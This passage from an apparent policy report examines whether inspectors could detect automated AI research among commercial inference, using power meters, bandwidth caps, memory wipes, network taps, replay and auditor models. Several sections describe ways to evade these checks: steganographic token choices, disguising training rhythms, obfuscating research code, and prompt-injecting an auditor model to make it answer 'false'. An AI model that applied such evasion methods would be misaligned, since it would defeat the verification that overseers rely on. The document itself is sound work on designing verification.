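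The **reuse of earlier context** depends on how soon an agent sends its next request, because serving software stores the results of processing earlier text only for a while. While they are stored, the chip doesn't need to prefill that text again. In one test in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, prefill for a turn with 21,600 tokens of context took about 0.15 seconds with the stored results and about two seconds without them. A difference of that size should be visible in a chip's activity.

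In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from stored results. Most of the misses happened after a person had stopped to read, think and type, by which time the system had often discarded the results. An agent working without a person would have fewer such pauses, so unusually high reuse might be a sign of autonomy. But customers also leave agents to work alone, and people in OpenAI's research organisation still often intervene in longer tasks. An inspector looking for high reuse could therefore flag a customer's unattended agent and miss a supervised research agent.

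**Tolerance for delay** doesn't distinguish research from customers' work, though it does separate an agent from a person waiting for a reply. A laboratory can run research at low priority on capacity customers leave free, but AI companies also sell cheaper processing for jobs that can wait for hours, and those jobs can fill the same gaps. The pauses while an agent waits for its tools are no more distinctive. In Zhu and colleagues' data, tool calls lasted from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that took longer than a minute made up 85% of total tool time. Research agents waiting for training runs would add to the long waits, but so would a customer's agent waiting for a large program to compile.

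**Run length** is also hard to read from a chip because the chip interleaves many sessions, and an inspector would need the serving software's logs to follow any one of them. Those logs would include some very long customer sessions. In Zhu and colleagues' data, one session in a hundred had more than 1,100 steps triggered by a tool's output rather than a person's message. *CacheWise* (2026) describes similar chains of model requests and tool calls among Claude Code users doing ordinary software development.

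*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers measured ten applications on a common set-up, including an agent for automated machine-learning research and an agent for office work. Both agents used the same model, kinds of tools and loop of reasoning and acting. The researchers chose the research jobs partly because they run longer and produce larger files. But the six properties they identify, such as heavy tool use and sessions that sit idle for minutes or hours, distinguish agents in general from conventional inference. They did not try to tell the research agent from the others by its signals.

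A fair test would record AI research and commercial programming on the same model and serving software, match the sessions for length and load, and try a classifier on new users and days. None of these studies did this. A classifier might well beat chance at first by picking up one laboratory's habits, such as unusually long instructions at the start of every session. But the laboratory could change those habits, and a commercial customer could adopt them. Without a step that AI research requires and commercial programming doesn't, a sensor has nothing comparable to the backward pass to detect.

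### Sorting inference by model or load

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one kind of inference from another using a GPU's performance counters, which record details such as how many bytes each small program on the chip loads. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but reading the counters increases running time by 1,200–5,300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

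The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a check of an operator's claim to run a model of at least a certain size. It searches for a smaller model that would also fit the counter readings, and if it finds one, the claim fails. The tests set the claimed size a quarter above or below the true one. This check could be useful if a laboratory does its research with an unreleased model much larger than the ones it sells. It would not reveal a new model of the same size as the old one, or help if researchers and customers share a model.

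*AGFT* (2025) describes a system that saves energy by adjusting a GPU's clock speed to its load. It uses seven measurements, such as the number of tokens in each processing round and the share of memory taken up by stored context. Five inference workloads of 5,000 requests each gave clearly different profiles. But these measurements describe the load on the chip, so a laboratory and a customer sending requests of the same length at the same pace should have similar profiles.

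Kimpson's method needs no examples of the forbidden work. An operator could declare only its customers' inference, and the detector would flag anything that looked different. When Kimpson left prefill out of the declared recordings, the detector flagged all of it, so it can distinguish phases of inference. But research agents running on the same model would produce the same prefill and decoding as the customers. To catch them, the inspector would need a more sensitive detector, and ordinary work already varies too much for that. In one check, Kimpson used about four minutes of decoding as the reference, and the detector flagged 11% of the windows from the rest of the same run and 29% of those from other days. The work was the same in all of these recordings, whereas real customers' work would vary far more.

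A more intrusive sensor might recover the text itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstruct users' text from the way some models send different tokens through different subsets of their weights. But an inspector with such a sensor would be reading customers' private conversations, and Rahman and Tajdari chose their signals to avoid that. Even then, the text would not always reveal its purpose.

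### Chips built only for inference

The three studies used GPUs, which can both train and serve models. Some companies make chips designed for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, which Rahman and Tajdari list among the hardware they did not test. A chip designer can make training impractical by leaving out what training needs most, such as high-precision arithmetic or fast links to other chips. Precision matters because each update to a weight is tiny. If a chip can store a weight only in steps of 0.1 and the update is 0.001, ordinary rounding leaves the weight unchanged.

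These limits would have to be strict, because a chip that is merely inefficient at training can still train. The backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A more drastic design would fix the weights of one model in the chip's circuits. Either way, inspectors would have to examine the design and check that the installed chips matched it, but they would not have to keep interpreting power readings while the chips ran.

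That would be an advantage for a rule about training. It would not separate research from commerce, because an agent needs only inference, and a chip that serves customers cheaply will run research agents just as cheaply. The same chip can also produce rollouts for a training run elsewhere. If an agreement restricted general-purpose chips and exempted inference chips, a laboratory could move all its research agents to the exempt chips and keep its general-purpose chips for experiments.

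## What can be read from a cluster or a whole data centre

On a single chip, a research agent and a customer's agent look alike. Across a whole site, inspectors can measure other things, such as cooling, total power draw and traffic between racks. They can take some of these measurements from outside the site, but others require equipment inside.

### What an observer outside can learn

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, used this to estimate the size of Colossus 2, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis. By 22 August 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse, the firm had counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, which provide about 200 megawatts of cooling. That is enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips.

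The estimate gives an upper bound on the site's capacity but reveals little about its use. At the average output per rack for typical coding requests, 1,500 racks could run about 5.4 million coding agents at once. The site would need the same number of chillers whether those agents worked for customers or for the laboratory, or whether it was training a model instead.

A meter on the power supply adds a record of how much energy the site uses. More computation takes more energy, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 GPUs and found that the energy used per operation varies too much for an inspector to work out the total computation and compare it with what the operator has declared. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the chip's voltage, and the meter shows none of these separately.

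In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than others. One tested schedule hid at least 0.41 on the same measure. Under the assumptions most favourable to the inspector, which include a chance to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. On a site with 1,500 racks, that corresponds very roughly to the work of 90 racks, well above the three to 34 that ten thousand research agents need.

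### The rhythm of a large training run

A site's power draw is more informative about the type of work than about the amount. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a way to find this rhythm with a meter that the operator does not control. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses track of the rhythm.

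They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, picking one frequency in each:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames.

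Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale relative to the middle value in the frame, and each frequency step (0.0625 cycles a second) that the path jumps subtracts one point from its score. A drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it with small jumps, while noise scores badly because its strongest frequencies in successive frames are usually far apart.

The researchers had no measurements from a real site, so they tested the method on simulated ones. At each simulated site, one main workload, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of peak power for AI work. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) shared the rest. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would raise a false alarm. The method then found every run whose rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of those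 with the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of runs whose drift reached 0.4 cycles a second.

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that only served customers. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by combining the evidence from all the windows in a day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. The meter can be fairly ordinary, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the method found only 32% of training runs.

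The researchers also simulated eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The method still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid much of the training. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the combined test still detected 87% of those runs.

This disguise also makes the model learn more slowly. A small model with 30 million weights trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the training settings were tuned to suit the disguise. Another form of the disguise required 267% more. With the first form, an operator would use nearly twice the compute and would still probably be caught. It is unknown whether the penalty is as large for a frontier model.

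These results are promising for a rule about large training runs, but they depend on the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements. They had to build the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real serving hardware, so the false-alarm rate at a real site could be quite different. The method also detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. In a further test, three classifiers that used more features of the power signal labelled inference as training at least 97% of the time when requests arrived in a regular pulse. Large batches of evaluations, or servers that only do prefill, might look similar.

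### Why many agents have no common rhythm

Research agents do not produce this signal because they do not have to wait for one another. Each sends its next request when its own tools have finished, and the serving software adds and removes requests at every step. Fluctuations in different racks therefore mostly cancel out.

Suppose that each of 1,500 racks has a power draw that swings by 30 kilowatts. In a synchronous training run the swings coincide, and the site's draw swings by

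1,500 × 30 kW = 45 MW.

If the racks work independently, the typical swing grows only with the square root of their number:

√1,500 × 30 kW ≈ 1.2 MW.

The same cancellation happens with customers' requests. An inspector who finds no rhythm has some evidence that the site is not running one large training job, but the site could still be running any mixture of commercial and research agents.

The agents' experiments differ because each test that trains a model has its own rhythm. In the simulations, the method still found the main training run when that run used only a fifth of the site's power, so a laboratory that devoted that much power to one experiment would risk detection. Many small experiments would be much harder to notice. Every simulated site had eight small background runs, with or without a large one, and the researchers set the threshold so that those eight would rarely trigger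 an alarm.

### Limiting traffic between racks

Inspectors with access to the inside of a data centre can make training impractical as well as look for signs of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that checking compliance with rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years. In one of its schemes, inspectors would install purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres. The simplest use of this hardware is to limit how much data passes between groups of chips.

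Large training runs divide their work among many groups of chips, each of which holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. Each group calculates how its batch would change the weights, and the groups must combine their results before the next step, or the copies would drift apart. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, explains that this takes extreme bandwidth and very short delays, and that performance can suffer badly when the chips are spread across several racks. Manufacturers therefore pack the chips tightly together.

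Copies of a model that only run inference each receive and return text independently, so they have no results to combine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated how network traffic differs between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group of chips would send and receive 1.3 terabytes of results at every step, or roughly 260 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A rack of 72 chips running the same model for users needs about 1.4 megabytes a second.

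Sarbakysh and Moskvin, working with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, then measured the traffic on a small cluster of two machines with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent an average of one to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference sent about ten kilobytes a second. Image generation used the most bandwidth of any inference they tried, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. A cap of one megabyte a second therefore let all the inference through but made the training runs too slow to finish in a reasonable time. The main exception was loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeded the cap, so an agreement would need a separate, supervised way to load models.

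Results from a cluster of four GPUs are weak evidence about a data centre with 100,000. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its output. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the method on experiments or reinforcement learning. They point out that it cannot distinguish between inference on different models, let alone inference for different purposes.

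It is also uncertain how well caps would work if developers learned to train with much less communication. So far, such methods are far behind frontier training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

### A design for capped racks

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more complete system, which nobody has built yet. Operators would divide a data centre into "pods", each just large enough to run the biggest model the agreement allows. For a model with about six trillion weights, a pod would be one rack of 72 GB200 chips. A device on the rack's external link would limit traffic to 125 megabytes a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would send each request to a randomly chosen pod, so pods could not easily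 pass work to one another. Cameras and spot inspections would protect the equipment.

The caps are meant to prevent the training of much larger models. Training one with 60 trillion weights would take at least 480 terabytes of fast memory, and a rack has 13.5, so each copy would need 36 racks connected only by capped links. Lucid Computing estimates that this would multiply the rack-time needed for training by at least 350, and more likely by 1,000 to 10,000. Without the caps, its example run would take 440 racks about three months. With a multiplier of 350, the operator would need 154,000 racks to finish in the same time, more than three times as many GB200 and GB300 racks as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

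Those multiples come from an analysis that Anthropic's Claude produced at the company's request, and they would be smaller for a model only slightly above the permitted size. The design is not meant to stop training that fits inside a single rack.

The design's treatment of agents matters more for automated research. The pods may only receive requests and return answers, so an agent's tools have to run elsewhere, and each tool's result comes back to the pods as a new request. Lucid Computing considers this the most burdensome requirement for developers but thinks they could meet it with modest changes to their systems. Research agents and customers' agents would need the same changes. A design that excluded agents would cut off a large part of the commercial market.

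### How much fits through the link

Take a cap of 10 megabytes a second for each rack, which is between the one in the small test and the one in Lucid Computing's design. An update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is one terabyte. Sending it takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds and each step needs one such update, the cap makes training about 10,000 times slower. Even at 125 megabytes a second, each update would take more than two hours.

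Text is tiny by comparison. At four bytes per token, the same link carries

10⁷ bytes per second ÷ 4 bytes per token = 2.5 million tokens a second.

With typical coding requests, an average rack generates about 125,000 tokens a second, a twentieth of that. The table compares some of the things a research operation might need to send.

| What crosses the link | Size | Time at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
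| A 30-token command that starts an experiment | 120 bytes | 12 millionths of a second |
| The full history of an agent with 128,000 tokens in view | 512 kilobytes | 0.05 seconds |
| Everything that 10,000 agents write in one second | 1.4 megabytes | 0.14 seconds |
| One update to a model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 28 hours |

Ten thousand research agents could thus send everything they write through one rack's link and use only a seventh of its capacity. They read more than they write, but chip speed also limits how much they can read. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack running a very large model can process at most 450,000 input tokens a second. That is 1.8 megabytes of text a second, or five to six megabytes with network overhead. Smaller models process input faster, so agents using them might need a higher cap, but customers using those models would need one too.

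If an inspector lowered the cap far enough to slow research agents, commercial agents would slow down at about the same point, because they send the same kind of text in similar amounts. The cap separates training from inference so well because training needs to send at least 100,000 times as much data, and there is no such gap between research agents and commercial ones.

### Wiping the memory

A cap on the data leaving a rack doesn't limit what builds up inside it, so inspectors could add periodic memory wipes. The operator would erase everything on the rack and reload only approved models, which would remove any changes to the weights since the last wipe. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send out at most 864 gigabytes in a day, so a daily wipe would erase its changes before it could finish sending a one-terabyte update.

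The inspector needs proof that the memory is empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of one method, filling the memory with numbers that the operator cannot predict. The inspector sends a starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate a series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. In that time, the processor in the tests could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation, but recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536, so a machine that had kept something else in that space would answer too late.

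Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of GB200 chips would take 43 minutes if inspectors ignored the disks. Including the disks would raise that to about 24 hours, because the drives slow down when they write continuously. The drive in the test was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 170. Daily wipes are therefore practical only if operators keep the disks outside the racks, and the company is still studying how to arrange that.

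A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3% of a rack's working time, whether the rack serves research agents or customers. An agent would lose nothing else, because the operator can store its notes and history elsewhere. Ten thousand agents with very long histories need 34 racks, and their histories come to about five gigabytes, or 150 megabytes per rack. If the operator wiped all 34 racks, sending the histories back through the capped links would take 15 seconds. The models would have to be sent back by the supervised route, and the chips would have to process the histories again before the agents could continue.

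### What the caps do to experiments

A supporter of caps could accept all of this and still argue that they would slow automated research by slowing its experiments. If the caps covered all of a laboratory's chips, any experiment too large for one rack would face the same obstacle as a frontier training run. The agents could keep proposing ideas at full speed, but would wait much longer to learn which ones worked at scale. Lucid Computing also expects its pods to disrupt debugging and custom low-level code inside the rack, which would hinder some research on inference software.

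This is a serious objection, and it means caps are more useful against automated research than their effect on the agents suggests. But one rack can do a lot of training. Lucid Computing's figures imply about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for a rack in training. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²² operations, so a single rack could do it in about 12 hours, and a laboratory with a thousand racks could run a thousand such experiments at once. The cap would hardly affect tests that only run existing models, such as comparisons of ways to prompt them.

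The objection also assumes that the caps apply everywhere. An agreement that allows some training, such as for small models or safety research, would probably leave some clusters uncapped. An agent on a capped rack could then start an experiment on one of those clusters with a 120-byte command.

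## What can be read from network traffic and its contents

A bandwidth cap limits the amount of data regardless of its content, so a command that starts an experiment passes as easily as a recipe requested by a customer. Inspectors could also record the traffic and check afterwards which model produced it, without seeing any of the text. They could perhaps read it too.

### How taps and hashes work

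A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one crosses into the other. If the verifier and the operator belonged to rival states, the verifier would want a complete record of the traffic, but the operator could not let customers' conversations or its own secrets leave the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes to satisfy both with hashes. A hash is a short number, here 256 bits long, that a program calculates from data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. An operator that hands over the hash of a record is therefore committed to that record, because an altered version would no longer match.

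*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) follows one request through such a system. A customer's question enters the cluster, and the model's answer leaves by the same link. The tap handles both as a plain stream of bytes. It calculates a hash for each group of network packets and sends the hashes out over a fibre that a splitter divides between the operator and the verifier. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator also keeps the text and a list of which hashes belong to which request.

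Perhaps weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them. The operator loads the matching text, the model and its settings onto isolated machines in its own building. The machines check that the text produces the recorded hashes, then rerun the model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the sample passed. If the text is missing, the operator fails the challenge, and if the output differs, the two sides investigate.

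The operator has to store a great deal of text. For a site with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate

2 × 10⁸ tokens per second × 200 bytes × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of the site, and the estimate is pessimistic because most of the 200 bytes are packaging around a single token.

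Hashes of very short messages could still reveal the text, because the verifier could hash likely phrases and look for matches. A specialised chip could guess sequences of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. The operator can prevent this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or by hashing many messages together.

### How many computations to replay

Replaying everything would take about as much hardware as the site itself, so the verifier relies on sampling. Suppose that it replays one computation in 1,000, chosen at random after the operator has committed to the record. A single undeclared computation then has a 99.9% chance of escaping. If the operator runs 1,000 of them, the chance that the verifier catches at least one is

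1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The chance of at least one failed replay is only about 10% with 100 undeclared computations, but 95% with 3,000. One failure may be enough, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement cannot risk being caught even once. A broken chip or a software fault can also make a replay fail, so the two sides would need to agree on how to tell faults from cheating.

The calculation assumes that each undeclared computation leaves a trace in the traffic. A tap on the outside link cannot detect work whose results never leave the cluster, and it is useless if the operator can send data out another way, such as through a hidden radio or a signal on the power line. Guards and sensors would have to rule out such channels.

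Verification by replay also depends on an honest replay giving exactly the recorded output. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next token. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can hide messages in them by choosing between nearly equally likely tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Sending everything that ten thousand research agents write would take only about 11 megabits a second.

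*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the tolerance is unnecessary. The verifier can reproduce inference results exactly if it knows the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the operator split the model across chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the system runs, and the operator can log it as a single number. The verifier can then use software to imitate the original chip's rounding. This is slow, but if the verifier replays one computation in 1,000, even replays that take ten times the original work add only 1% to the site's computing.

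### Who runs the replay

The verifier would prefer hardware it trusts. It could then confirm which weights and code produced an output and check them against a list of approved models. But that hardware would handle the operator's weights and its customers' text, and the verifier might have built it to leak them.

Cankaya would therefore put three small clusters inside the operator's building, cut off from every other network. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each supply one, and no result would leave unless all three agreed. A small, simple device would give the fast chips in these clusters the input but withhold the recorded output. A compromised chip could not then simply return the expected answer, so the chips would not have to be trustworthy.

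Some leakage may be unavoidable, and even a little could be enough to transmit a research finding. At one kilobit a second, a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a four-kilobyte description of a new training method would take about half a minute.

If the operator ran the replay on its own hardware instead, the verifier would see only hashes, sizes and the amount of computation. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) argues that this is enough to rule out frontier training. A workload is compartmentalised, roughly, if it divides into separate computations that each start from the same fixed model and code, take in and send out little data, and use a limited amount of compute. Inference naturally has this property. A request with a million tokens of context needs about four megabytes of input. A training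 step also needs the results of all earlier steps. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bytes per weight, those results come to 16 terabytes, four million times as much as the input to the inference request.

Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training method designed to evade the check would fail it. The operator would reveal almost nothing, so this check may be the easiest form of replay for rival states to accept. But it is the least useful form against automated research. An agent with 128,000 tokens in its context needs about half a megabyte of input and passes easily. Even an agent running on a secret model would pass, because the verifier never learns which model ran.

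A **zero-knowledge proof** could show which model ran without revealing its weights. The operator computes a proof that a model it has committed to produced a given output, and anyone can check that proof. But according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient known system takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, and that it proves a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, which can differ slightly from the model that actually ran.

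Even slow proofs are practical if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya uses figures from an older system, zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. His example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving 17 billion requests a day. A hundred GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day, and if all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, he expects each proof to take ten times as much computation.

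That limit still allows nearly five million requests a day, but a large research workforce would exceed it. At 300 output tokens per request, ten thousand agents would make about 100 million requests a day, or 0.6% of the total. If the agents ran on an unapproved model, about 65 of their requests would appear in the sample every day.

Another method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of which code it is running. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip, which rival states might not do. Few customers can get such statements today. *Beyond Training* found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered them for inference, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any. It expects that companies could comply with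 a legal requirement to provide them within two to three years.

### Why research on an approved model passes

None of these checks catches a research agent that runs on an approved model, because replay proves which model ran but not what it was used for. The agent's proposals, code and notes are genuine outputs of that model, so they would all match on replay even if the verifier checked all of a million research requests instead of one in 1,000.

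Cankaya considers the use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to catch. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking that an operator's declarations are accurate from checking that the declared work is allowed. Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap for the first check and leave the second to a later stage.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) gives a formal example with two programs. One develops a photograph and returns it. The other returns the same photograph but also uses it to adjust a model's weights. If both programs are on the approved list, a customer who checks only for a valid signature and a place on the list cannot tell that the second program is learning from the photograph. A stricter inspector could read both programs and find the difference. Reading the programs may not help with research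 agents, because a laboratory and its customers can run identical ones.

An approved-model list could still slow automated research. Cankaya suggests that the list cover internal use as well as public release. A laboratory then could not use a new, better model to develop the next one until the new model had passed its evaluations, and replay on verifier-trusted hardware would probably detect any earlier use. Depending on how long approval took, the delay could remove much of the advantage of using each new model to build its successor.

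Cankaya would also list the scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools. An inspector could refuse scaffolding built specifically for AI research, but a general coding agent can do research too, and its customers need it for other work. Scher warns that digital rights management, the closest precedent he finds for restricting what a chip may run, has a poor record of stopping people from playing copied music and films.

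### What addresses and timing could add

An output's destination might reveal its purpose even if replay cannot. Text for a customer leaves the company, while a research agent's text goes to the company's own code repositories and clusters. An inspector could record where each output went, when it was sent, and how long the session lasted, without reading the text.

The proposed taps deliberately destroy much of this information because an operator could hide messages in the order and timing of packets or in the routing details in their headers. The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe overwrites the free header fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Its hashes cover only the packets' contents, so a verifier that wanted to know their destinations would need a separate log and a reason to trust it.

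Gateways make the traffic log less useful. Outside traffic usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it and forwards it to the racks. At the racks, customers' and researchers' requests may both appear to come from the gateway. A tap outside the gateway could record the outside addresses, but a cloud platform that resells the model to thousands of businesses might appear as a single customer.

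Whether text leaves the company is a better sign, but internal products make it less reliable. When someone uses the company's chatbot, the model may send its answer to the company's own web server, which passes it on, so the model's traffic is internal even though a member of the public will read the answer. Office work by the company's own staff also produces internal traffic. If a contractor buys access to the model to do research for the company, the output leaves the company as it would for any other customer.

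The research traffic could also be small. Ten thousand agents write about 350,000 tokens a second, less than 0.2% of what the 100,000-GPU site in the storage estimate produces. Inspectors would have to find that traffic among all the company's other internal traffic.

Session length is no better a sign of automated research in network traffic than it was on the chip. Steady traffic through the night could come from research agents or from customers on another continent. Metadata might expose a careless laboratory that kept its agents in one building connected only to its training clusters, but a laboratory that expected inspection could route the agents' traffic through the same gateway as everyone else's.

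### What the text would reveal

Reading the traffic would often show whether an agent was doing AI research and for whom. Anyone who knew the field could recognize AI research in the transcript of the agent comparing two orderings of training data, and file names or instructions might show that the research was the laboratory's own.

Sampling works well here too. If ten thousand agents make 100 million requests a day, a sample of one in 1,000 requests contains 100,000 of theirs. If a classifier recognised only a tenth of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 17 million sampled requests, it would raise about 27,000 flags a day, compared with 17,000 without the agents. An inspector who knew the usual level would notice the increase.

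But the usual level of flagged requests is hard to know, because customers also do AI research. If 1% of the other requests came from universities and start-ups working on AI, the classifier would correctly flag about 17,000 of their requests. A growing market for AI research tools could produce the same increase as a secret programme. The inspector would need to know who sent the flagged requests, which brings back the problem of contractors and gateways.

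Taps would make classifiers much more useful to outsiders, because they help prove that the screening covered everything, which Scher considers the hard part. With taps and hashes, the operator commits to all its traffic before the verifier chooses what to screen, so it cannot leave out incriminating conversations. The verifier can also rescreen stored records with better classifiers later, which could catch research that a laboratory had disguised from earlier ones.

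A laboratory could try to disguise AI research in its network traffic. Its agents could rename the variables in training code to make it look like a sales forecast, or split a task into pieces that revealed little on their own, such as a request to speed up one calculation. Scher compares this to jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model or its filters into letting forbidden content through. The laboratory might also train its agents to hide their meaning in innocent-looking text. Disguises would probably make the agents slower and less reliable, but nobody has measured by how much.

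### Privacy, retention and secrets

Customers give AI models medical records, legal advice and unpublished code. Some pay for zero data retention, a contract under which the AI company does not keep their inputs and outputs after answering. Epheia's *Your AI provider promises non-retention. Can you prove it?* (2026) points out that customers cannot check this promise for a particular session. Epheia has an interest in this complaint because it sells a product that it says can prove deletion, but zero data retention clearly conflicts with replay. The storage estimate by Cankaya and colleagues assumes that the operator keeps a full year of text.

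A shorter retention period would ease the conflict. The verifier could choose its sample every evening, and the operator could delete the rest once the checks were done. Customers would still have to accept storage for a day, and the verifier could not recheck old records with better software. If zero-retention customers were exempt, a laboratory could run its research through an exempt account.

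Stronger privacy technology would make inspection even harder. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, a system that hides customers' text from the company running the model. The company's GPUs do the calculations that need the weights, but only on masked numbers. The steps that use readable text run in a protected virtual machine that the company cannot look into. A company using such a system would have no readable text to hand over, so an inspector would need access to the customer's protected machine to read it.

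A research agent's transcript may contain a company's most valuable information, including the methods that a rival state's inspectors would most like to learn. Military and intelligence agencies would refuse to let foreigners' machines read classified work. They would probably ask for an exemption, which a state could then use to hide its automated research inside a classified contract.

### Auditors that report only a verdict

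An April 2026 Lawfare article suggested a way around this. Two states could agree on a program, and one could run it on its private data. The other would see only the result and proof that the agreed program had run on the right data. If the program is an AI model that reads transcripts, it can judge their meaning without any person reading them.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, one of the prototypes Cankaya reviews, a language model reads private files and may answer questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand questions reveal at most 250 bytes. If the verifier chose the questions, a rival could still use them to find out whether the laboratory used a particular training method, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

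Such an auditor would need little computation. Reading a transcript takes roughly as much computation as prefilling it, so a model of similar size that read one in 1,000 transcripts would add about 0.1% to the site's work. Making the auditor reliable against an operator that wanted to deceive it would be much harder. The operator could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the auditor in the text it reads, such as an order to answer "false". The laboratory writes its agents' instructions, so it could plant such text in them after testing it on its own copy of the auditor.

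The two parties would also have to agree on which model judges the work. Cankaya's design releases a verdict only if every party's machines reach the same one. That is reasonable for replay, which has one right answer, but two different models would often give different verdicts on whether a piece of programming counted as AI research, and each mismatch would start an investigation. If the parties used one model to avoid this, each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the model's training.

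Anthropic runs a system called Clio that analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. Anthropic has used it to find coordinated misuse, but deliberately does not use its results to penalise anyone automatically. A treaty auditor could work the same way, so that an answer of "unsure" or "true" would lead to questions for the laboratory instead of a finding that it had broken the agreement.

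### What exists so far

Most of the individual parts exist in some form, but nobody has put them together at a working data centre.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, which Deutsche Börse uses to record trading traffic | A version that hostile states would both accept |
| Packet scrubbing | A prototype built on a programmable network switch | A version wired into fixed circuits |
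| Tap, hashing and scrubbing in one device | A simulation running at about 39 megabits a second | Hardware for a large site, which may send 320 gigabits a second |
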